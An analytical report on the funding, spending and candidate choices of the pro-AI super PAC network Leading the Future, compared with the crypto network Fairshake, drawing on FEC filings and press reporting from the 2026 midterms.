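The list of receipts includes the Andreessen Horowitz gift twice. One entry shows $25 million from the company, and two more, labelled "partnership attribution", show $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The FEC attributes a partnership's gift to both the partnership and its partners, and it treats some limited liability companies the same way. The founders' entries are memo items, so they do not count toward the total.

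Both descriptions of the gift therefore have a basis in the form. Claypool, who was counting corporate money, used the company's entry. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) used the founders' entries, and NOTUS wrote that each man "personally" gave $12.5 million.

Adding the founders' donations to Andreessen Horowitz's counts the same money twice. Campaign Legal Center (2026) did this in a complaint to the FEC in May 2026, by which time the firm had given another $25 million. The complaint listed $50 million from the firm and $25 million from each founder. With the Brockmans and Perplexity, the list comes to $125.1 million, and the complaint opens by saying that a handful of investors had put "over $125 million" into the network. The donations on the list actually came to $75.1 million. The inflated sum is almost the same as the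 total the network announced in January, so a reader could easily take the complaint as confirmation of the announcement.

### Where the money went

Leading the Future spent only $539,408 on its own operations in 2025. About $386,000 of that went to Prusik Partners, a company in Henderson, Nevada, mostly for management consulting, legal fees and website work. It spent another $89,000 on polling, and nearly all the rest went to a law firm and a compliance consultant.

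The larger payments went to other parts of the network. On December 15, Leading the Future gave $5 million each to American Mission, its Republican arm, and Think Big, its Democratic arm. It gave the nonprofit Build American AI $500,000 on October 9, listed on the form as a "donation". NOTUS reported that the committee gave "$5 million each" to the two arms "and the advocacy arm Build American AI", wording that suggests the nonprofit received ten times the actual amount. A $5 million gift to the nonprofit would have pushed total disbursements above $15 million, but they were $11 million.

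The arms filed their own reports the same day. Think Big had received $5.5 million, including $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway. American Mission had received $5.25 million, including $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, which appears to be controlled by Joe Lonsdale. The network had named both men as supporters when it launched, but neither appeared in Leading the Future's own report.

Outside donors gave $50.1 million to Leading the Future, $500,000 to Think Big and $250,000 to American Mission, for a total of $50.85 million. This excludes the $10 million that moved between the three committees. Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans supplied 98% of the total. Bloomberg Government reported a combined figure of $50.8 million, which is consistent with this total if Bloomberg left out interest.

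Bloomberg Government put the three committees' combined cash at $49.6 million. Leading the Future had $39.3 million and Think Big nearly $5.4 million, which leaves about $5 million for American Mission. NOTUS gave American Mission's cash as $5.25 million in one place and $5 million in another. The lower figure is more likely, because the committee had received $5.25 million and had begun buying advertisements in December.

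The filings show much less about who did the work. Campaign Legal Center found that by the end of April 2026 Think Big had paid 96.8% of its $6.7 million in spending to one company, Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had paid about 94% of its $4.4 million to another, Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies date from October 30, 2025, are registered in Delaware, and use the address of a mailbox service in Nevada. No other federal committee had reported paying either of them.

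A 1983 FEC opinion lets a committee name only its main contractor, and not the contractor's suppliers. But the opinion concerned a contractor that was separate from the committee, negotiated at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center alleges in a complaint that Lantern and Summit Ridge don't meet those conditions and exist to hide the real recipients, which would be illegal. The sums have since grown. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) put the money routed through new Delaware companies at more than $30 million by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

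### The missing $74 million

The announced $125 million exceeds the $50.85 million in disclosed donations by about $74 million. The network could have been counting unpaid pledges, or money held by its nonprofits and any committees registered only with a state, which do not report to the FEC.

The network announced $70 million in cash on hand, but its super PACs had $49.6 million. Unlike money raised, cash on hand can't include promised donations, so if the announcement was accurate, groups outside the FEC's system were holding about $20 million.

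Donors had probably promised but not yet paid a large part of the $125 million. If they had paid all of it, the network would have had to spend $55 million before the end of 2025, since only $70 million was left. The three super PACs had spent about $1 million outside the network, so the nonprofits and state groups would have had to spend about $54 million in a few months, and Build American AI only launched publicly at the end of October. By mid-October 2026, after the whole primary season, the network's super PACs had spent $37.6 million on candidates, according to Citation Needed. It is hard to believe that the nonprofits spent more than that in late 2025 with so little notice.

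An earlier fundraising claim also seems to exceed what the network had received. On October 29, 2025, Axios reported that Leading the Future said it had already raised $100 million. By then the super PAC had received $50.1 million from donors. Build American AI could have had the rest, but less than three weeks earlier the super PAC had given it $500,000, which would be an odd gift to a group that already had tens of millions of dollars.

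Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that the network was claiming more than $140 million by April 2026. The table compares each announced total with what outside donors had given the three super PACs by the same date.

| Date | Announced total (millions) | Disclosed donations (millions) | Difference (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | $100 | $50.1 to $50.85 | About $50 |
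| End of December 2025 | $125 | $50.85 | About $74 |
| End of March 2026 | More than $140 | $75.85 | At least $64 |

Between January and April, disclosed donations grew by $25 million, all of it from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, but the announced total grew by only about $15 million. The January total therefore probably already included at least $10 million of that gift, and perhaps all of it, even though the money arrived in February. If the network had left the gift out in January, its April total should have been at least $150 million. The announced figure of "more than $140 million" could include $150 million, but an organisation advertising its strength would normally have used the bigger number.

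State committees probably explain very little of the gap. Leading the Future gave them nothing in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but the super PAC had already reported receiving that money. Campaign Legal Center checked Florida's records and found no other contributor to the committee. State committees could account for part of the gap only if other donors gave directly to a different one.

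### The second Brockman gift

Leading the Future had also said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told The New York Times that the second half would arrive in the first quarter. The money did not arrive in the first or second quarter, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Times and The Wall Street Journal.

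In June Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a message that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He wrote that he felt terrible about how much the super PAC had distracted people at the company. Ten days earlier OpenAI had published a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. Brockman had always described the gift as personal, but some employees saw it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In July some of these employees announced a joint gift of over $200,000 to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's change of mind. The group has an interest in saying so, but Brockman's message to staff is consistent with the claim.

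This second promise could explain the January figures. If the $125 million included $25 million each still to come from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans, the gap shrinks from $74 million to about $24 million, which the nonprofits would have raised themselves. If they held $20 million of that at the end of the year, they would have spent roughly $4 million, including the $500,000 from the super PAC, which is a believable amount for a campaign about two months old.

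The same two donors would also account for the $100 million claimed at the launch, since each had given or promised $50 million by early 2026. But the network has not published a breakdown, and its totals are round numbers, so other combinations would fit nearly as well. If this explanation is right, a fifth of the money announced in January never came.

### What arrived in 2026

Leading the Future's first-quarter 2026 report to the FEC shows $25,225,222 in receipts, $13,351,524 in disbursements and $51,144,870 in cash on March 31. The donations came on February 11, with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz again giving $12.5 million each. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) again described the money as theirs rather than their firm's. Nearly all the spending was another $5 million for each party arm and the $3 million for Florida.

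Leading the Future gave each arm another $10 million in the second quarter and ended June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The transfers alone would have reduced its cash to $31.1 million, so it could not have received another large donation that quarter. Citation Needed's tracker, updated after mid-October, still listed the total raised by Leading the Future as $75.1 million, the same amount donors had given by the end of March. Andreessen Horowitz gave two thirds of that, and the rest came from the Brockmans, except for $100,000 from Perplexity.

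The tracker's total for the whole network is higher, at $80.8 million, because it adds $5.5 million for Think Big. Think Big had reported receiving that same amount by the end of 2025, including $5 million from Leading the Future. If the tracker counted that transfer as new money, outsiders had given the super PACs about $75.9 million, which is the safer figure to compare with Fairshake's. According to Bot Mutiny, Sledge found that the network had $34 million in cash at its latest filing before the election.

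These totals stop in mid-October at the latest, so they would miss anything given in the final weeks of the campaign. They also leave out donations to Build American AI. NOTUS reports that such a nonprofit must tell the Internal Revenue Service each year the total it raised. The 2025 figure would show how much of the missing $74 million the nonprofit had, but not who gave it.

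## How closely does Leading the Future copy Fairshake's organisation and funding?

Leading the Future took its committee structure, one of its two leaders and its largest donor from Fairshake. Its funding is much weaker. Fairshake has received large donations from several companies in two consecutive election cycles, while almost all of Leading the Future's money came from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans, and the Brockmans have stopped giving.

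When Leading the Future launched, Moore (2025) compared it to Fairshake in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*. In the table below, Fairshake's 2024 figures come from the FEC, Citation Needed and Fairshake's own announcement. Its 2026 figures come from Claypool and from PaidForPolitics' *Who is spending to shape crypto regulation?*, a page that compiles FEC filings.

| Feature | Fairshake network | Leading the Future network |
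|---|---|---|
| Parent registered | March 2023 | August 2025 |
| Democratic arm | Protect Progress | Think Big |
| Republican arm | Defend American Jobs | American Mission |
| Parent's own advertising | $40.7 million in 2024 | None reported by late April 2026 |
| Strategists | Josh Vlasto | Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt |
| Main donors | Coinbase, Ripple, Andreessen Horowitz | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman |
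| Main donors' share of gifts to the parent | 83%, to September 2024 | 99.9%, to September 2026 |
| Corporate share of contributions | About 60%, 2026 cycle to March | 67%, or under 1% if the Andreessen Horowitz money is personal |
| Raised by the December before the election | $78 million (announced) | $50.85 million (in filings) |
| Given to the parent by the September before the election | $162.5 million | $75.1 million |
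| Spent on candidates | $133.0 million in 2024; $154.7 million in 2026, to November 11 | $37.6 million, to mid-October 2026 |
| Affiliated nonprofit | Cedar Innovation Foundation | Build American AI |

### A parent committee and two party arms

Both networks collect most of their money in a parent committee, which passes much of it to one arm that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans. A federal election advertisement has to name the committee that paid for it, but not that committee's donors. Voters in a Democratic primary usually see the name Protect Progress or Think Big, while those in a Republican primary usually see Defend American Jobs or American Mission. These names don't show that the same network also supports the other party, so Democrats who would object to that have no obvious reason to distrust an advertisement from Think Big.

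The advertisements also tend to avoid mentioning the industry. Moore (2026), in *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing*, found that the ads Fairshake's arms ran in 2024 never mentioned crypto, and that Think Big's attacks on Alex Bores hardly mentioned AI regulation. Leading the Future's arms are more open about AI on their websites, which Campaign Legal Center attached to its FEC complaint. Each arm promises, in nearly identical words, to back candidates of its party who have "a pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" and to oppose those who do not.

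Separate arms also let donors fund only one party. Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, gave to Think Big, and Joe Lonsdale's company gave to American Mission. Conway still regretted his gift, according to a remark by his employee Jay Carney in October 2026. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) argues that the network repeated Fairshake's mistake of courting donors from both parties and then alienating some with partisan moves. Separate arms may keep voters from noticing that the network supports both parties, but they probably do less to hide this from large donors, who follow the news.

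Unlike Leading the Future, Fairshake advertises in its own name as well as through its affiliates. In 2024 it paid for the attacks on Katie Porter itself, which left its Democratic affiliate, Protect Progress, free to spend mostly in support of Democrats. Leading the Future leaves the advertising to its affiliates, so its Democratic affiliate had to put its name on the campaign against Bores, a Democrat.

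Leading the Future has also divided its money more evenly between its Republican and Democratic arms than Fairshake has. By the end of June 2026 it had given each arm $20 million. In the 2024 cycle Fairshake gave its Republican arm, Defend American Jobs, $54.6 million and its Democratic arm, Protect Progress, $31.7 million. The gap in their spending has since widened. According to PaidForPolitics, the crypto network had spent $154.7 million by November 11, 2026, including $105.0 million by Defend American Jobs and $30.3 million by Protect Progress.

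### Vlasto and Moffatt

Josh Vlasto helps lead both networks, and Moore reported that they share staff. At Leading the Future, Vlasto works with Zac Moffatt, who was digital director for one of Mitt Romney's presidential campaigns, so the network has a leader from each party as well as an arm for each. Vlasto is also Think Big's treasurer and must file its reports with the FEC.

The two networks describe their plans in similar terms. Claypool recounts that in 2025 Vlasto promised an "aggressive, targeted strategy" to make pro-crypto voices heard in the 2026 races. On its website, Leading the Future describes its task as "identifying, maintaining, and growing pro-AI candidates". The networks share a strategist, so their similar tactics are not evidence that the two industries separately discovered what works.

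### Where the money comes from

Leading the Future relied on fewer large donors than Fairshake. In the 2024 cycle, Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz each gave Fairshake about $45 million, so it could have lost any one of them and still had about $90 million from the other two. Leading the Future had expected $50 million each from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. When the Brockmans withheld their second $25 million, it had only one large donor left.

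Fairshake's donors have kept giving. Fairshake began the 2026 cycle with $64.2 million in cash, and Claypool found that it had taken in another $135 million by the end of March 2026. Ripple gave the network $48.5 million and Coinbase gave $33 million. At the end of March, the three crypto committees held $170.4 million, slightly more than the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, according to Moore. Leading the Future's parent committee then held $51.1 million.

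It is less clear whether Andreessen Horowitz still funds Fairshake. Claypool lists no gift from the firm to Fairshake in the 2026 cycle and suggests that the firm's priorities have shifted to AI. Moore still names the firm among Fairshake's top donors, though he may have been counting both cycles. Claypool also counts only corporate gifts, which made up about 60% of Fairshake's contributions, so the count would exclude any money the firm's founders gave personally.

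Whether contributions count as corporate or personal matters much more for Leading the Future than for Fairshake. If the Andreessen Horowitz money is corporate, companies supplied about two thirds of the AI network's funds, slightly more than their share of Fairshake's. If it belongs to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz personally, they and two other people supplied nearly all of the network's funds.

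Leading the Future's donors are in a different position from Fairshake's. Coinbase and Ripple, which fund Fairshake, are operating companies that give in their own names, and the crypto bill before Congress would directly change the rules for their business. Andreessen Horowitz, which funds Leading the Future, is an investor with stakes in many companies, in crypto as well as AI. No large AI developer appears among the donors to Leading the Future's super PACs.

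Some crypto money now goes to newer groups that support only or mainly Republicans. The twins Tyler and Cameron Winklevoss, who founded the Gemini exchange, gave about $21 million in Bitcoin to one of these, Digital Freedom Fund. Cantor Fitzgerald, a Wall Street firm, gave $10 million to another, Fellowship PAC. Like Leading the Future, Fellowship announced far more money than it had reported in its filings. It announced $100 million in pledges in September 2025, but had reported only $11 million in receipts by the end of March 2026 and had spent $4.5 million on candidates by November 11.

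### The two networks at the same point in their first cycles

Leading the Future's early fundraising kept pace fairly well with Fairshake's. In December 2023, nine months after registering, Fairshake announced that it and its affiliates had raised $78 million. Leading the Future's super PACs reported $50.85 million for a period of less than five months. Fairshake's figure may include pledges, since it comes from an announcement rather than a filing.

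Leading the Future's fundraising fell behind Fairshake's in the election year. By the end of September 2024, donors had given Fairshake at least $162.5 million, about twice the total it had announced the previous December. By the same point in 2026, Leading the Future's parent had received $75.1 million, and it reported no new donations for the third quarter, as Hashim and Irwin found. Fairshake's three main donors had each given another $25 million in May 2024, but only Andreessen Horowitz did the same for Leading the Future.

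Hashim and Irwin put the AI network's spending at $28.4 million in mid-October 2026, while Citation Needed counted $37.6 million. The higher figure fits the network's accounts better. Outside donors had given its super PACs about $75.9 million, and the network had $34 million left at its last report before the election, according to Bot Mutiny. That implies total spending of about $42 million, enough to cover $37.6 million on federal candidates, the $3 million for Florida and some overheads.

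Fairshake's network spent $133.0 million over the 2024 cycle. Leading the Future's spending total runs only to about three weeks before the election. Even if it had spent all its remaining cash on candidates after that, its total would have been a little over half of Fairshake's.

### OpenAI's distance from its president's gifts

Coinbase and Ripple have always been open about supporting Fairshake, but OpenAI has tried to distance itself from Leading the Future. It explained its position most fully in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1. OpenAI said it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal, and said it neither directed the network nor had "visibility into their operations". It also objected to advocacy groups that use astroturfing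 (presenting an organised campaign as a spontaneous one by ordinary people).

*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, challenged this account. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who advised on setting up the network. People in AI policy circles also believe that he picked Vlasto to help run it, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Lehane was consulted at the beginning and has no current involvement.

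The more serious challenge came from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, part of the network. He told Transformer in a text message on May 3 that four entities funded the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make its decisions. OpenAI's spokesperson said the Brockmans had not given to Build American AI either.

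Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Greg Brockman. The super PAC that the Brockmans funded gave Build American AI $500,000, so their money could have reached the nonprofit without a direct gift. OpenAI does not appear in the super PACs' filings, which partly supports its denial. But the nonprofit's donors are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI gave to it.

OpenAI employees had pushed for the June statement. Some had pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May, according to Transformer. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe the staff pressure on Brockman. An AI company may find it hard to openly support a political campaign that its researchers dislike, even if its leaders want to.

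OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz have also come to disagree on policy, which makes the network harder to run. In 2026 OpenAI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois bill that regulates AI developers. Build American AI endorsed it soon afterwards, but by then it had already passed. The American Innovators Network, another group that Andreessen Horowitz backs, opposed both SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, which Leading the Future came to support. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have influenced the network but doesn't prove it, and endorsing a bill that had already passed carried little risk. Still, if Leading the Future follows OpenAI towards stricter rules, it risks displeasing Andreessen Horowitz, its only remaining large donor. Fairshake's main donors, by contrast, have had a bill they all want.

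### The nonprofit and state elections

Stand With Crypto, launched by Coinbase, is another crypto advocacy group alongside Fairshake's nonprofit. It grades politicians on their support for the industry. Leading the Future keeps most of its advocacy within its own network. In 2025, it and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws.

Some of the nonprofit's other work has embarrassed the network. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group critical of the industry, highlighted a WIRED investigation by Taylor Lorenz into how Build American AI used vendors to recruit left-leaning influencers on TikTok and Instagram. Part of the campaign presented Chinese AI as a threat. The agency that ran the campaign told Lorenz that it reported directly to Vlasto, according to Transformer.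 In June 2026, days after OpenAI criticised astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

Fairshake's reported spending has gone to congressional races, but Leading the Future also has a committee for the Florida governor's election. It has since added a federal super PAC, Building the Future, to support data centers. The new super PAC had reported no donations by the end of September 2026, but it spent $400,000 in October to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina.

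### The complaint about Delaware companies

On May 5, 2026, Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that both of Leading the Future's party arms were hiding whom they paid by sending more than 90% of their spending through two new Delaware companies. Think Big had paid $6,499,447 to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had paid $4,123,003 to Summit Ridge Media Group.

Federal law requires a committee to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, along with the date, amount and purpose. A 1983 FEC opinion, which is central to the complaint, usually lets a committee leave out its contractors' own suppliers. But the commission has since decided that this exception does not apply if the contractor merely passes money along or lacks an arm's-length relationship with the committee.

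In one such case, Woody Jenkins's 1996 Senate campaign used its media firm to pay a phone-bank company connected to the white supremacist David Duke. Jenkins admitted that he wanted to keep the company's name out of the campaign's reports. In another, Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a consulting firm to pay an Iowa state senator for his support.

The new complaint has no equivalent of the phone-bank company or the state senator, because Campaign Legal Center does not know who ultimately received the money. It also does not know who owns or runs Lantern and Summit Ridge. Its evidence is circumstantial but extensive. Besides sharing a founding date and having no outside clients, the two companies have no websites. Think Big also reported paying Lantern for polling, research, direct mail, television advertising and several kinds of consulting, an unusual range for a company only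 a few months old.

Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests two reasons why suppliers might want to stay anonymous. They may fear criticism for helping to fight AI regulation, or be wary of working openly for a bipartisan network because politicians press consultants to serve only one party. The second reason would be a drawback of copying Fairshake's two-party design. Concealing suppliers is not unique to AI groups, however. Campaign Legal Center has filed similar complaints against Lead Left, a super PAC active in Democratic primaries, and Brandon Herrera, a congressional candidate in Texas.

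The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they comply with campaign finance law, according to *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026). They also kept using the companies. In an FEC filing, American Mission reported another payment of $101,980 to Summit Ridge on June 5, a month after the complaint. By late October, Summit Ridge had received $17.4 million and Lantern $21.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny.

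The law is less settled than Campaign Legal Center suggests. In 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about MAGA PAC, reasoning that a committee must name a contractor's supplier only if the contractor merely passes the money along. Campaign Legal Center has challenged that dismissal in court.

The FEC had too few members to rule on the new complaint during the election. It needs at least four of its six commissioners to approve enforcement actions, and it had had fewer than four since the spring of 2025, Greenwood (2026) reported on December 7 in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*. The Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, who would join the two remaining Democrats. Even if they are confirmed, the commission will have a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, and any one of the four members could block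 a case by dissenting.

### Sports betting adopts the model

The online betting companies FanDuel and DraftKings have also set up a super PAC, Win for America. By the end of March 2026, each had given $19.5 million of its total of about $43 million, all of which came from companies, according to Claypool. An unnamed spokesperson told Axios that its backers were looking for candidates who would "thoughtfully approach regulation" and keep sports betting legal.

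Like Fairshake, Win for America gets its money from a few companies with a direct interest in regulation, and it puts that interest ahead of either party. It had raised $43 million, more than half of Leading the Future's total by the same date, but attracted much less attention. FanDuel also gave $500,000 to each of the four main party super PACs for the House and Senate, while DraftKings gave that amount only to the Senate Republican one.

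The betting companies have adapted the model to their own regulators. States decide whether to allow sports betting and how heavily to tax it, so reporters expected Win for America to concentrate on state legislative races. It has been passing money to state-focused groups such as Win for Pennsylvania, whose spending is not counted in the federal totals for candidates.

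## How do the two networks choose candidates in both parties?

Fairshake and Leading the Future look for candidates who support their industry's main aims in Congress, and they spend in similar ways. Both help friendly incumbents in safe seats, try to decide primaries for open seats, and attack a few prominent critics. Each network supports candidates in both parties, but in 2026 both spent more supporting Republicans than supporting Democrats, and neither spent anything against a Republican.

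### Helping friendly incumbents in safe seats

Both networks have helped Ritchie Torres, a Democrat with a very safe seat in the Bronx. Fairshake spent a small amount to support him in 2024. Think Big spent $1.12 million on him in 2026, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a page that compiles the committee's filings.

Such advertising can earn goodwill because candidates typically notice who is spending on their behalf, Ian Vandewalker told The Texas Tribune (2026). Vandewalker studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice. The money can also protect an ally from a primary challenger. Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $2.8 million supporting Torres in 2026, all but $5,000 of it in the primary, according to White's *Election results*.

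This kind of goodwill costs fairly little. Most of the races that crypto and AI super PACs entered were safe, but White found that the groups spent only $10.6 million supporting safe winners, compared with $92.4 million in 16 competitive races. White counts a general election as competitive if independent raters call it a toss-up or see one side as only slightly ahead.

### Trying to decide open primaries

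When an incumbent leaves a safe seat, a network can help choose someone who may hold it for decades. Defend American Jobs spent $7.2 million supporting Kentucky congressman Andy Barr's run for the Senate seat Mitch McConnell was leaving. It had also helped Barr in 2024.

A much smaller sum can pay for a large share of the advertising that supports a House primary candidate. American Mission had spent about $747,000 by late February 2026 on Chris Gober, a lawyer running for the Texas seat of retiring Republican Michael McCaul. That was nearly half of the advertising money spent to support him in the primary, according to AdImpact figures in the Tribune's report.

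Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the strategy is "to elect kindred spirits". On this view, the AI groups gain reliable votes without having to change anyone's mind. Roberts warned that new members may have little say over which policies Congress adopts. The groups' spending may therefore take years to affect policy, as those members gain seniority.

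The networks sometimes back a candidate who is already the clear favourite in an open primary. American Mission stayed out of the first round in a Lubbock district, where Tom Sell won 40% of the vote, more than twice as much as any rival. It then spent about $579,000 supporting Sell in the opening weeks of the runoff.

### Attacking a few critics

Fairshake confirmed in September 2026 that it would spend $30 million against Sherrod Brown, who was trying to return to the Senate from Ohio. Senate Democrats had blocked the CLARITY Act days earlier, according to Raw Story's *Panicked crypto bros lash out against familiar foe* (2026). Senators who had voted against the bill could see that Fairshake might spend against them too. Brown himself had lost his seat in 2024 and had no vote on the bill, so the spending could hardly have been punishment for its defeat.

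Fairshake announced another $15 million in October. Brown (2026), in *The crypto crowd thinks they can buy this Senate seat*, told supporters that the industry wanted to keep him out "because I won't let them write their own rules". He also used the announcement to ask for donations toward a $2.5 million goal before that night's filing deadline. A public threat can therefore help its target raise money, though Brown's goal was far less than Fairshake was spending.

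Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had pushed for a stricter version of the state's AI law. Its affiliate Think Big spent $8.16 million against him, nearly six times what it spent on Jesse Jackson Jr., the Democrat it supported most heavily. Bores would have had one vote out of 435 in the House, so the spending makes more sense as a warning to other state legislators who might write strict AI laws.

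Both networks concentrated their attacks on very few people. Leading the Future spent all of its opposition money against Bores. Fairshake directed about 83% of its spending against Democrats at Brown and Juliana Stratton, a candidate in the Illinois Democratic primary for Senate. A network doesn't need to attack every critic if the others fear being next, and White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage in Congress depends on that fear.

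### What a candidate has to support

The crypto industry can judge sitting House members by their recorded votes on the CLARITY Act. In October 2026 Fairshake endorsed 32 members who had voted for it. The test is convenient because it applies equally to both parties and members can't easily meet it with vague promises.

Newcomers have no voting record, so they have to signal their views in other ways. According to a summary in Ben's Bites' *How some candidates for the midterms are using social media posts*, *The New York Times* described candidates using social media posts and niche buzzwords on their websites to attract crypto and AI money. American Mission spent about $511,000 supporting Jessica Steinmann, a Texas Republican whose website has sections on both industries. She promises to cut regulation so that the United States leads in AI and to "keep crypto entrepreneurs here at home".

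Leading the Future has had to rely more on such statements because most federal AI bills have stalled before reaching a vote. It looks for candidates who support a national framework and whom it considers the most "pro-innovation" on AI, according to Political Bytes' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* (2026), which summarises reporting by NBC News.

Candidates' stated positions on AI do not always predict which network will support them. Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican, called for uniform national rules and promised to help write President Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", which is close to what Leading the Future wants. Yet Mealer's support came from Defending Our Values, part of the rival Public First network, which wants to preserve states' authority.

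A super PAC may oppose a candidate with friendly views if the opponent is more useful to it. Fairshake spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska, although Osborn had spoken positively about crypto. The spending supported a sitting ally, Republican Pete Ricketts, in a race that had become unexpectedly close. White thinks the likely reason was Ricketts's seat on the Senate Banking Committee.

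Crypto groups have also turned against someone they helped elect. Protect Progress supported Shomari Figures, an Alabama Democrat, in 2024. After the state redrew his district to favour Republicans, crypto groups spent more than $200,000 opposing him and supporting his Republican opponent. This suggests that they considered who was likely to win as well as who had been friendly to the industry.

### How the money divides between the parties

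*Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that the Fairshake network spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats. Those figures omit the money spent against Osborn, which the table adds. The table also gives the same breakdown for Leading the Future. It uses Citation Needed's *Fairshake* and *Leading the Future* pages, along with earlier figures that Citation Needed published in July 2026.

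| Spending (millions) | Fairshake, July | Fairshake, latest | Leading the Future, July | Leading the Future, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Republicans | $29.8 | $74.8 | $9.3 | $18.8 |
| For Democrats | $21.0 | $30.5 | $7.2 | $10.6 |
| Against Democrats | $13.8 | $35.7 | About $8 | $8.2 |
| Against an independent | $0 | $13.5 | $0 | $0 |
| Against Republicans | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $64.6 | $154.5 | $24.7 | $37.6 |

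Of the money Leading the Future's network spent supporting candidates, 64% backed Republicans, compared with 71% at Fairshake. Total spending by its Democratic and Republican committees was even. Think Big, the Democratic arm, spent $18.8 million. American Mission spent $16.3 million and Building the Future, the network's data center super PAC, spent $2.5 million, all of it for Republicans, for a combined $18.8 million. But Think Big used 43% of its money to attack a Democrat, which left less for supporting Democratic candidates.

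Fairshake favored Republicans more than the table shows. Attacking Brown in a general election had the same purpose as supporting his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, as did attacking Osborn to help Ricketts. Adding the $19.7 million against Brown and the $13.5 million against Osborn to the $74.8 million for Republicans gives $108.0 million, or 70% of everything Fairshake spent. This total excludes the $10 million against Stratton, which helped her rivals in a Democratic primary.

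A network could endorse equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans but spend most of its money on one Republican, so the number of endorsements in each party is a poor guide to where the money went. In 2026 Fairshake put $56.6 million into the Ohio Senate race, nearly twice what it spent supporting Democrats in all races.

Leading the Future supported about twice as many Republicans as Democrats but spent more per Democrat on average. Its filings show support for 16 Democrats, and Citation Needed's count of 50 candidates, including Bores, implies about 33 Republicans. The network spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, including $5.2 million for Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Excluding Graham, it spent an average of about $425,000 per Republican, compared with about $665,000 per Democrat.

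Both networks shifted their spending toward Republicans as the general election approached. Fairshake spent $89.9 million after the July count, about a tenth of it supporting Democrats. Leading the Future spent another $12.9 million, almost three quarters of it supporting Republicans. This is partly because a network can support candidates from both parties in primaries without helping either party against the other, but in a close general election it has to choose between them.

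In 2024 Fairshake spent about $20 million to elect two Democrats in competitive Senate races. In 2026, none of its eight largest efforts supported a Democrat for the Senate. The most it spent supporting any Democrat that year was $6.5 million, for Christian Menefee in a U.S. House district in Texas.

Republicans had been asking Fairshake for more help. In May, they were angry that it had not yet said which races it would enter, although it had $165 million and their party had delivered major wins for crypto, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026). Their complaints may have influenced Fairshake's later spending, but so may the Senate Democrats' vote against the CLARITY Act. Leading the Future faced pressure from advocacy groups, which wrote to a group of Democrats in April urging them to reject its support, Axios reported.

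### What the ads talk about

Fairshake's 2024 advertisements covered topics from border security to the cost of insulin instead of crypto, according to Axios' *No crypto talk in the election ads crypto paid for* (2024). A Politico article reposted in Crypto Wealth Hacks' *Crypto has quietly become one of the biggest electoral players* (2024) described several of them. In an Ohio advertisement, a woman who makes uniforms for female police officers said Bernie Moreno had invested in her business. An Iowa advertisement covered Representative Zach Nunn's military service and his work to lower child care costs.

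Fairshake continued this approach in 2026. Its attack ads made the Illinois primaries more negative, even when the ads had nothing to do with digital currency, according to Axios' *Crypto industry quietly powers negative campaign ads in Illinois* (2026).

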